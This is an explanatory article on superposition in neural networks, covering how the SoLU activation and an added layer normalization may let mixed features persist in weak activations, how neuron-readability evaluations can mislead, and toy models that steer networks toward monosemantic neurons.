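# How superposition moves into unregularized parts of networks designed to be monosemantic

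## Features, superposition and where a transformer can store them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. For each input, a network produces long lists of numbers called activations, and each entry in a list corresponds to a neuron. Researchers would like each neuron to represent something a person could name, such as French text or a curve in an image, but most neurons in language models do not. Some researchers have responded by building monosemantic-by-design networks, whose architecture or training objective is chosen so that every unit represents one thing.

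A network designed to be monosemantic can still contain superposition that its headline score does not show. The pressure toward clean units acts on one part of the network, and unrelated features can go on sharing units elsewhere, or at activation values too small for anyone to check. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at Anthropic. Changing the activation function of transformer language models produced more readable neurons, but there were signs that a normalization step was restoring mixed features that the new function had shrunk.

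### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most work in the field models a feature as a direction in activation space. In this model, if each feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum of all the $x_i W_i$. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

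The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and loosely favored "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", though they conceded that this is slightly circular. Treating each feature as a single direction is also a simplification. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to quantities that language models represent along curves and to concepts that take up several dimensions.

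A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. A typical polysemantic neuron fires for cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons behave this way. It holds that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions instead of perpendicular ones. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This error is called interference.

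Superposition implies polysemantic neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives this from the pigeonhole principle: if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must represent several features. The converse is false. If two features lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers the original. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and co-workers showed in 2024 that random initialization can also put several features on one neuron, even in a layer with room for all of them.

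Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. So a count of mixed neurons does not measure superposition, and a layer full of clean neurons is weak evidence that the network as a whole no longer has it.

### Why overlap lowers the loss

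Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the task involves three features. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise. The network must encode the three values in two numbers and then reconstruct all three. Its loss is the squared error summed over the features.

It could give features 1 and 2 an axis each and leave feature 3 unrepresented. The error is then 1 whenever feature 3 is present, so the average loss is $p$.

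The network could instead place the three directions 120° apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Any two then have a dot product of −½. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero.

| Features present | Dot products | After the ReLU | Squared error |
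|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

A feature on its own is reconstructed perfectly. Two together are reconstructed at half strength, and all three cancel out. If each feature is present with probability $p$, weighting each case by its probability gives an average loss of $\tfrac32 p^2 + \tfrac32 p^3$. At $p = 0.01$, this is about 0.00015, roughly 66 times less than the loss of 0.01 from dropping feature 3. At $p = 0.5$, the triangle does worse (0.56 against 0.5). The two losses are equal near $p = 0.46$, or at exactly $p = \tfrac13$ if the network that drops feature 3 outputs that feature's average value instead of zero.

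The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a feature that is active alone causes an error of −½ on each of the other two, and for rare features the average loss is about $1.5p$. Rescaling the readout reduces the loss to about $p$, which is no better than forgetting one feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that such arrangements emerge during training without being designed in. Their toy model compresses a feature vector $x$ to $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, with errors weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the model represented only the two most important features, each on its own axis, when the features were almost always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A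 version without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

The arithmetic above assumes independent features, but real features are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal, leaving the network with less interference to filter out.

At Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the trade-off into a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$, the fraction of a dimension it gets, as

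$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

In the triangle, each feature has capacity $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total. At the minimum of the loss, features that share dimensions all have the same marginal value $\lambda$, so a little more capacity for any of them would lower the loss by the same amount. A feature whose marginal value is above $\lambda$ even with a full dimension gets one to itself, and a feature whose marginal value is below $\lambda$ even with no capacity gets none. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, which has quadratic activations, a feature shares dimensions if its importance lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $k$ is the kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that tends to be high for rare features. This range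 is empty at $k = 3$ and widens as $k$ increases.

In a network designed to be monosemantic, a rule that each neuron in one layer may hold only one feature can exclude features that would still lower the loss. Training then favours storing them in any other part of the network that can hold them with tolerable interference. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a single layer, so extending their argument to a whole transformer is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

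### A transformer block, step by step

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

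A block adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through an MLP layer. Attention consists of several heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the values it computes from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The MLP layer treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to that list, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The entries of the longer list are the neurons.

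Before each of these two reads, a normalization step rescales the vector. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only rescales. In both cases, scaling a vector down to a tenth of its size leaves the output practically unchanged.

Features could be mixed in several of these places. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have as many again. They conclude that the layers must be communicating in superposition. They infer this from the counts rather than from measurements of features, but the argument applies to ordinary transformers that were not designed to be interpretable.

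Attention patterns can share heads in a similar way. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly invented several attention patterns that each need one head, then trained a model with fewer heads than patterns to reproduce them. The resulting geometry was much like that of the earlier toy models.

Even when units are monosemantic, the connections between them can contain interference. Anthropic's 2026 note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies out the direct weights between tokens, learned features and outputs in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight raises the loss whenever it has an effect, and it appears to exist only because so many connections have to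 pass through 256 dimensions.

### Privileged bases

Asking whether a unit is monosemantic makes sense only in a layer with a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out its individual coordinates. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the usual activation functions act on each coordinate separately, so rotating the activations first would change the result. The residual stream has none, because layers read and write it through matrices. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix to compensate, and have the same network in different coordinates. (This is not quite exact with LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean treats one direction specially.) Embeddings and the vectors inside attention heads also lack a privileged basis.

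A coordinate of the stream that responds to fifty features is therefore little evidence of superposition, because those features might separate neatly in another equally valid set of axes. A score computed on MLP neurons carries no information about the stream. To look for mixing there, researchers must first estimate the feature directions. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a model trained after the network itself to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues expected, but did not measure, a stronger pressure for superposition in places like the stream, because nothing there pushes features to align with the axes.

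In practice, the stream's coordinates are slightly special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. That is still far from one feature per coordinate. The extreme values persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that is the same in every rotated basis. They tentatively attributed the values to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate the parameters, train with plain gradient descent and rotate back, you get the same model as you would have without rotating, whereas with Adam you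 get a different one.

### Where the mixing can go

If the loss rewards storing many rare features, and a designer penalizes mixing in only one place, where does the mixing go?

When a design discourages superposition in the neurons, the network may drop features rather than store them elsewhere, and so predict worse. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing the total size of the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. A design may also make room for the features, for instance by using many more neurons with only a few active at a time. But when a network of ordinary size predicts as well as before and its neurons now look monosemantic, there are three outcomes to consider.

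One possibility is that features which once overlapped in the MLP neurons now overlap in the residual stream or the attention heads. Training can get around restrictions that don't help the model. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU and a bias to the hidden layer of a toy model that didn't benefit from the ReLU, training made every bias positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

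Features can also stay mixed in the same neurons, at activation values the metric leaves out. The toy models contain neurons with one heavily weighted primary feature and several faint secondary ones. Nearly all of these neurons' strongest activations come from the primary feature, while their weaker activations come from a mix of features. An evaluator who looks only at the top examples will therefore judge such a neuron monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues later acknowledged this weakness in the evaluation they had used for *Softmax Linear Units*.

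Alternatively, the superposition may have been outside the MLP neurons all along. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer probably already stores more features than it has dimensions, and a penalty on MLP neurons does not apply to it.

Superposition has relocated when an unregularized part of a network mixes features more than the same part of a comparable ordinary network does, because of pressure applied elsewhere. An unregularized part is any component, or any range of activation values, on which the pressure toward monosemanticity does not act. Suppose a designed network has monosemantic neurons and a residual stream that holds three features per dimension. If the stream of an ordinary network with the same prediction loss also holds three, nothing has moved. If it holds two, the design has pushed features into the stream. Examining only the designed network can't distinguish these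 cases, because its stream holds three features per dimension in both.

The losses have to match because a network that has dropped features will look less crowded everywhere. Weak activations need the same comparison. If they mix unrelated features, that counts as displacement only if the mixing is worse than in the ordinary network's neurons. These comparisons are hard to make because outside toy models nobody has a list of the features a network should contain.

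## SoLU: mixed features return through layer normalization

Elhage and colleagues called their new activation function the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. On its own, it made the models worse at predicting text. They fixed this by adding an extra layer normalization, but later suspected that the normalization had brought back mixed features.

### How SoLU favours single neurons

Most language models of the time used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so GeLU passes large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero. It acts on each neuron separately. SoLU swaps the sigmoid for a softmax, which makes each neuron's output depend on the whole layer:

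$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

$x$ holds the pre-activations, the values that reach the neurons before the nonlinearity. The fractions are the softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1, so one neuron can gain weight only if others lose it. If four neurons receive (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 gets a weight of 0.476 and each 1 gets 0.024, and the outputs are about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The ratio of large to small values rises from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the outputs. This is similar to lateral inhibition in neuroscience, in which active cells suppress their neighbours.

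SoLU also penalizes a feature that spans several neurons. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its length, while (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) and keeps only 31%. Part of that gap arises because the first vector is longer, but (2, 0, 0, 0), which is as long as the second, still keeps 71%. This penalty pushes training toward giving each important feature its own neuron.

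With SoLU and no other change, the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts a loss of this kind, since overlap between features improves a network's predictions.

They then inserted an extra LayerNorm between SoLU and the second matrix of the MLP layer. With this change, SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The losses usually differed by about 0.01 nats or less, out of a total between 1.6 and 3 (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). On seven standard language tests, the two kinds of model did about equally well overall, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. All the training settings came from earlier work on ordinary models, so the comparison probably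 isn't biased in SoLU's favor.

Elhage and colleagues studied the neurons' activations from before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives only the LayerNorm's output.

### What LayerNorm undoes

For a vector $y$, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - \mathrm{mean}(y)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}.$$

Real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, then scale and shift each entry by trained numbers. If we ignore both for now, $\mathrm{LN}(\alpha y) = \mathrm{LN}(y)$ for any positive $\alpha$.

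The denominator of the softmax is a single positive number, shared by every neuron in the layer. LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x * e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x * e^{x}),$$

where $*$ multiplies entry by entry. The softmax denominator therefore has no effect on what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could train a model with $x * e^x$ and switch to SoLU afterwards. The two versions would make identical predictions on every input, and only the values a researcher reads off the neurons would differ.

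A layer of four neurons shows the consequences.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.00, 0.02, −0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the first vector is six times as long as the second. After LayerNorm, both have length 2, and the second is exactly what it was before SoLU. The first neuron's value for the spread-out pattern is 12% of its value for the concentrated one before LayerNorm and 58% after. Someone looking at the neuron's strongest activations before LayerNorm would find the spread-out pattern far down the list, even though the next matrix receives it at more than half strength.

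The input in the last row is the sum of the first two inputs. The spread-out pattern almost vanishes. After LayerNorm, every entry is within 0.01 of its value when the concentrated feature appears alone. The first neuron gets nearly all the softmax weight, and LayerNorm cannot restore the others because it rescales all four neurons by the same factor.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that SoLU layers have two tiers of features. On this account, neuron-aligned features dominate the layer whenever any of them is present. The remaining features span several neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then enlarges what SoLU had shrunk. Superposition may therefore be "smuggled through" in small activations, as they put it.

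The recovery is generally less complete than in the table. LayerNorm restores a vector's size, but SoLU also changes the proportions between its entries. LayerNorm fully recovers (1, −1, 1, −1) because its entries take only two values and SoLU keeps the larger one larger. But applying LayerNorm directly to (2, −1, 1, −2) gives (1.26, −0.63, 0.63, −1.26), while applying SoLU first gives (1.70, −0.74, −0.24, −0.72), which depends much more on the first neuron. Some pressure towards single neurons therefore survives the normalization, which would explain how more readable neurons and superposition could coexist.

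The small constant can also limit how much LayerNorm restores. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with half the pre-activations at 1 and half at −1, the variance after SoLU is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With a constant of $10^{-5}$, a common choice, LayerNorm would restore the vector to only 8% of its full size. Patterns that involve fewer neurons or occur in a narrower layer would be restored more fully. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues applied both the softmax and the LayerNorm to separate blocks of neurons, which has the same effect as narrowing the layer.

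### The blinded comparison of neurons

To measure readability, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons at random from each of their ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. Some of the authors evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and spent a minute or two looking for a pattern. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

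In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The model with LayerNorm but not SoLU had a share about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

These three results differ in reliability. For models with up to 40 layers, the comparison uses 240 neurons of each kind, and the gap of 25 percentage points is more than five times the standard error. At 64 layers the gap is about five neurons out of 60, roughly one standard error, so the data are consistent with a small gain or none. The halfway result is also based on 60 neurons. Its margin of error covers almost the whole range, so it can't establish how much of the gain comes from LayerNorm alone.

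Elhage and colleagues offered two guesses about the largest model. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, or something about depth or training may weaken SoLU's effect. Their only support for the first guess was their impression from browsing that the neurons were more sophisticated.

The three evaluators also disagreed about ordinary neurons. Two found about 40% of them interpretable and the third found about 20%, while all three put SoLU at around 60%. It emerged in conversation after the unblinding that the third had been less willing to overlook small activations. A stricter standard might therefore favour SoLU even more. However, all three saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where SoLU has already shrunk anything spread out. Being strict about small values there would not expose features that LayerNorm later enlarges.

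### One neuron before and after LayerNorm

If LayerNorm enlarges hidden features, a neuron that looks interpretable before it should look less so after it, mostly at low activation levels. Elhage and colleagues compared examples from before and after LayerNorm, across the range of activation, for a variety of neurons. They formed a strong impression that, for neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples after LayerNorm failed to fit the apparent meaning, particularly among weak activations.

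One author then tried to measure this for a single neuron, which responded to the words "left" and "right", especially where they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before. He knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which came from after while he sorted them. Elhage and colleagues warned that this could have biased the result, but thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

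The effect is probably real, since it follows from the algebra that LayerNorm enlarges weak activations when no neuron in the layer fires strongly. But for the same reason, the effect is weak evidence of hidden features. LayerNorm would also enlarge meaningless fluctuations, so unrelated text would appear among a neuron's weak activations whether or not the model used them. One could test whether the model uses these activations by setting them to zero after LayerNorm and measuring how much the loss rises.

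The check also did not compare the left/right neuron with one from an ordinary network with the same loss. Ordinary neurons are often badly mixed at low activations too, so the check cannot establish displacement. The result shows only that, within one network, mixing is greater after LayerNorm than before it.

### Superposition or easier training?

The main argument for hidden features is therefore the change in loss. SoLU raised the loss, and LayerNorm, which undoes the suppression of spread-out features, lowered it again. But Elhage and colleagues originally added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that superposition accounted for at least part of the improvement.

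Scale is a plausible explanation. Softmax weights add up to 1 however many neurons there are, so the average weight in a wide layer is very small. Suppose the initial pre-activations in a layer of 4,096 neurons are drawn from a standard normal distribution. A typical GeLU output is then about 0.65 and a typical SoLU output about 0.0009, roughly 700 times smaller. The next weight matrix can grow to compensate, but until it has grown a lot, the MLP layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

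An extra LayerNorm in this position also helps ordinary networks. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added several normalization and scaling steps to transformers with GeLU neurons, including a LayerNorm right after the activation function. The additions were meant to even out the gradients, which were much larger in early layers than in late ones. In a model with 125 million parameters, removing only that LayerNorm raised perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.016 nats. GeLU does not suppress features for spanning several neurons, so the benefit of LayerNorm there did not come from reversing such a suppression.

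Elhage and colleagues equate a 5% change in model size with about 0.01 nats, so a model 30 to 50% smaller has a loss roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher. The benefit that Shleifer and colleagues measured would account for between a tenth and a quarter of what LayerNorm recovered for SoLU. The conversion is rough, and the two groups used different data, but it suggests that the general advantages of LayerNorm are too small to explain the whole recovery. However, SoLU creates a problem of scale that GeLU doesn't have, and LayerNorm could help far more in a network whose activations start out hundreds of times too small.

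The claim that SoLU doesn't reduce performance may also be slightly off, because the ordinary models in the comparison had no extra LayerNorm. If adding one would have improved them by the same 0.016 nats, SoLU performs slightly worse than an ordinary model with the extra LayerNorm.

The table sets out what Elhage and colleagues reported for each combination. The percentages apply to models with up to 40 layers.

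| Network | Performance | Interpretable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline | About 35% |
| Ordinary with extra LayerNorm | Not reported | About halfway (16 layers only) |
| SoLU | Like a model 30–50% smaller | More, but no figure |
| SoLU with extra LayerNorm | Like a model 0.95–1.05 times the size | About 60% |
| SoLU with a fixed multiplier | Not reported | Not reported |

The control in the last row would best separate the two explanations. It would replace LayerNorm with a constant multiplier for each layer, large enough to bring SoLU's average activation up to the size LayerNorm gives it. The next matrix could absorb this constant, so it wouldn't expand what the network can compute, and any improvement must come from easier training. SoLU shrinks spread-out vectors relative to concentrated ones, and the constant would preserve that difference in relative size. If the loss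 recovers with the constant, scale was the problem and there is little reason to believe that mixed features are smuggled through LayerNorm. If it recovers only with LayerNorm, the improvement depends on rescaling each input differently, as the two-tier hypothesis requires. Training an ordinary network with each option would also show how much of the gain is unrelated to SoLU.

This would leave one gap, because normalizing each input separately might also make training more stable. A second control would remove the LayerNorm from a finished model. A 2024 project at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small by gradually removing its LayerNorm steps during further training. The final loss on web text was 3.014, compared with 2.989 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. GPT-2 has its LayerNorm in different places,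 so the result doesn't apply directly to SoLU, but it shows that LayerNorm can be removed from a trained model. In a SoLU model, the two-tier hypothesis predicts a much larger increase in loss, concentrated on inputs where no neuron fires strongly.

Some independent evidence suggests that SoLU networks do not recover everything the activation suppresses. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took small SoLU and GeLU models of three and four layers and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, with a trained linear map between the two residual streams. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's stream into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse.

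Difficulty in training the linear map could have produced such a gap, so Brown and colleagues also joined each model to a copy of itself. SoLU models were easier to join this way than GeLU models, and both mixed combinations did worse than GeLU joined to GeLU. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, much as narrowing them would. If so, a SoLU network may hide some features and lack others. However, the experiment did not vary the LayerNorm, and a linear map would also miss information that the SoLU model stores in a less accessible form.

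Elhage and colleagues regarded the recovery as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis over other accounts of polysemantic neurons. If the recovery happened mainly because LayerNorm made training easier, it is not evidence for that hypothesis.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the 660-neuron study. They had hoped that a neuron that was monosemantic when firing strongly would usually be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially in networks designed so that large activations look clean. They now consider the measure a poor guide for experiments with architectures.

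SoLU shrinks everything except concentrated activity. This changes which inputs activate a neuron most strongly, and those are the inputs the evaluators saw. A neuron can therefore score better because it has fewer features or because the same features now appear lower in its activation range, and the score doesn't show which happened.

A rare second feature can go unnoticed even among a neuron's strong activations. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) collected up to 100 examples for each neuron in GPT-2 small, all with activations of at least 75% of the neuron's maximum, and grouped them by what had triggered the neuron. For one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second by almost 50 to 1. A random sample of 20 such examples would miss the second behaviour about two times in three. If the sample included one example of it, the neuron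 would still easily pass a test that requires a single rule to explain 80% of firings.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) changed the procedure in *Towards Monosemanticity* to avoid the weakness they saw in the earlier study. They divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, sampled examples from each, and scored every interval separately against one overall explanation. A blinded annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 units, which were either neurons in a one-layer transformer or features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from those neurons. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for learned features, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

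Even a good unit can be much less selective when it is barely active than when it is strongly active. One learned feature responds to Arabic script, which made up 98% of the tokens on which the feature was strongly active but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Arabic script accounts for just 0.13% of the training text, so even 25% is far above chance. Still, an evaluator who saw only the top examples would think the feature responds almost exclusively to Arabic script.

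Bricken and colleagues argue that the upper range matters most because larger activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, the effect is nearly proportional to the activation. This supports focusing on the upper range for their features and for ordinary neurons, but the case is much weaker for SoLU neurons read before the extra LayerNorm, which can make a small value large before it reaches the next matrix. A fairer test of SoLU would score neurons after LayerNorm and across their whole range, and compare them with ordinary neurons from a model with the same loss.

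### A net gain, by the authors' account

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had made many features essential to the loss harder to study than in an ordinary model. They worried that someone who looked only at SoLU activations would overlook these features and believe they understood the whole layer. They still considered SoLU an improvement because they could now understand neurons that they previously couldn't.

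The difference was greatest in early layers. Despite considerable effort, the researchers had made almost no progress on the early MLP neurons of ordinary models. In SoLU models they quickly found neurons that assemble words from pieces, such as one that fires on the "ing" of "Trending" when the tokenizer has split the word in two. Three others respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to the English word. In middle layers they found a neuron for numbers that count people. Near the output, some neurons help output words one piece at a time. One fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "nappies".

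"Softmax Linear Units" checks a few of its interpretations of neurons against the neurons' effects on the output. In a one-layer model, a neuron that fires on base64, a way of writing data as random-looking letters and digits, also raises the probability of mixed-case strings and lowers that of common English words. These effects match the neuron's apparent meaning. Such checks support the claim that SoLU produces some useful neurons, despite the doubts about LayerNorm, but they don't show how much of the layer's computation those neurons perform.

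By October 2023 several of the same researchers had given up on this approach. Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons stayed mixed even when only one could fire at a time, so they concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models.

### How later papers restate the finding

"Softmax Linear Units" (Elhage et al., 2022) hedges nearly every statement about hidden features, saying that SoLU "may" hide them and that LayerNorm "may" let superposition through. Later papers often repeat these claims without the hedge, and some don't mention the hidden features.

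*Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents a method for describing neurons automatically and tests it on a six-layer SoLU model. It reports that such models "have been shown" to contain more neurons representing a single feature, but the blinded study measured whether a neuron's strongest activations suggested one pattern at a glance. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) says SoLU makes neurons readable without significantly reducing performance, but its summary omits the hidden features and the extra LayerNorm on which that performance depended.

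Other papers describe SoLU's drawback more definitely than the evidence allows. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says that SoLU adds monosemantic neurons but makes other neurons less interpretable. The original concern was about features that belong to no single neuron, and the blinded study found no group of neurons that had become harder to interpret. Foote writes that polysemanticity was in effect pushed into other neurons and into the LayerNorm. However, Elhage and colleagues saw the mixing in the weak activations of the same neurons, and LayerNorm only rescales its input.

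The newest of these reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, says in its text that LayerNorm "can amplify" suppressed neurons that remain polysemantic, but its summary table states as fact that "Layer normalisation smuggling displaces superposition". The review uses this to argue for constraining the whole network instead of one layer. That may be good advice, but SoLU supports it less firmly than the table implies, because the original work did not compare the hidden mixing with that of an ordinary network or separate it from the benefits of easier training.

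In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) write that lower activations "can mask" polysemantic neurons without eliminating them, which is the wording that best fits the evidence. Their design sets all but a fixed number of neurons in each MLP layer to exactly zero, so the zeroed neurons have no faint activity for a later step to amplify.

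## Toy models in which some neurons stay mixed

It is hard to say what SoLU's weak activations are for, but in a toy model the experimenters choose the features, so they can trace what the remaining mixed neurons do. In one such model, a small group of mixed neurons had a simple function. Other experiments, at Anthropic, found neurons that stayed mixed even though superposition was impossible.

### A task with known features

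Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on a task they called the feature decoder. Each example starts as a list $f$ of 512 feature values. A feature is present with probability 1/64 and then has a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight features are present at a time. A fixed random matrix $P$ compresses the list to 64 numbers, and the network must reconstruct all 512 values from these. It has one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons:

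$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(L_1 P f + b), \qquad y = L_2 h.$$

The loss is the squared error between $y$ and $f$. The network's input is constructed to hold 512 features in 64 dimensions, and the task is to separate them. The network has twice as many neurons as features, enough for each feature to have its own neuron.

To score neuron $i$, Jermyn and colleagues switched on each feature $j$ alone at full strength, an input they write as $F_j$, and compared the largest response with the sum of all the responses:

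$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h_i(F_j))}.$$

The denominator also includes a tiny constant for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. Neurons that score above 0.999 count as monosemantic.

### Steering training with a negative bias

Jermyn and colleagues first trained several copies of the network that differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They all reached the same loss, but higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999 for monosemanticity. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers couldn't work out what those networks were doing.

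Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so they did not respond to weak inputs, which are likely to be interference. Polysemantic neurons had positive biases.

This suggested steering training by starting every bias near −1. At first, the typical input to a neuron is only about 1/8, so no neuron fires and there is no gradient. Jermyn and colleagues therefore added a small weight decay, which gradually pulls the biases towards zero until neurons begin to fire. They switched it off for the second half of training so that the finished network would be a minimum of the ordinary loss.

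The steered networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was as low as before or slightly lower. They did about as well as the best network trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the loss. An L1 penalty changes which solutions are best, while the negative bias only changes which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

The method is somewhat fragile. When the task was to output absolute values instead, a negative starting bias worked only if the decay was also slow or the learning rate high. With GeLU neurons, the starting bias had to be close to −1. The researchers also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

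### What the leftover neurons contribute

Even the steered networks kept some mixed neurons. Each network had 64 inputs and exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, which responded to most of the features. The number of these neurons tracks the number of inputs. With 32 inputs, 33 neurons had a bias above 0.05, and with 128 inputs, 130 did.

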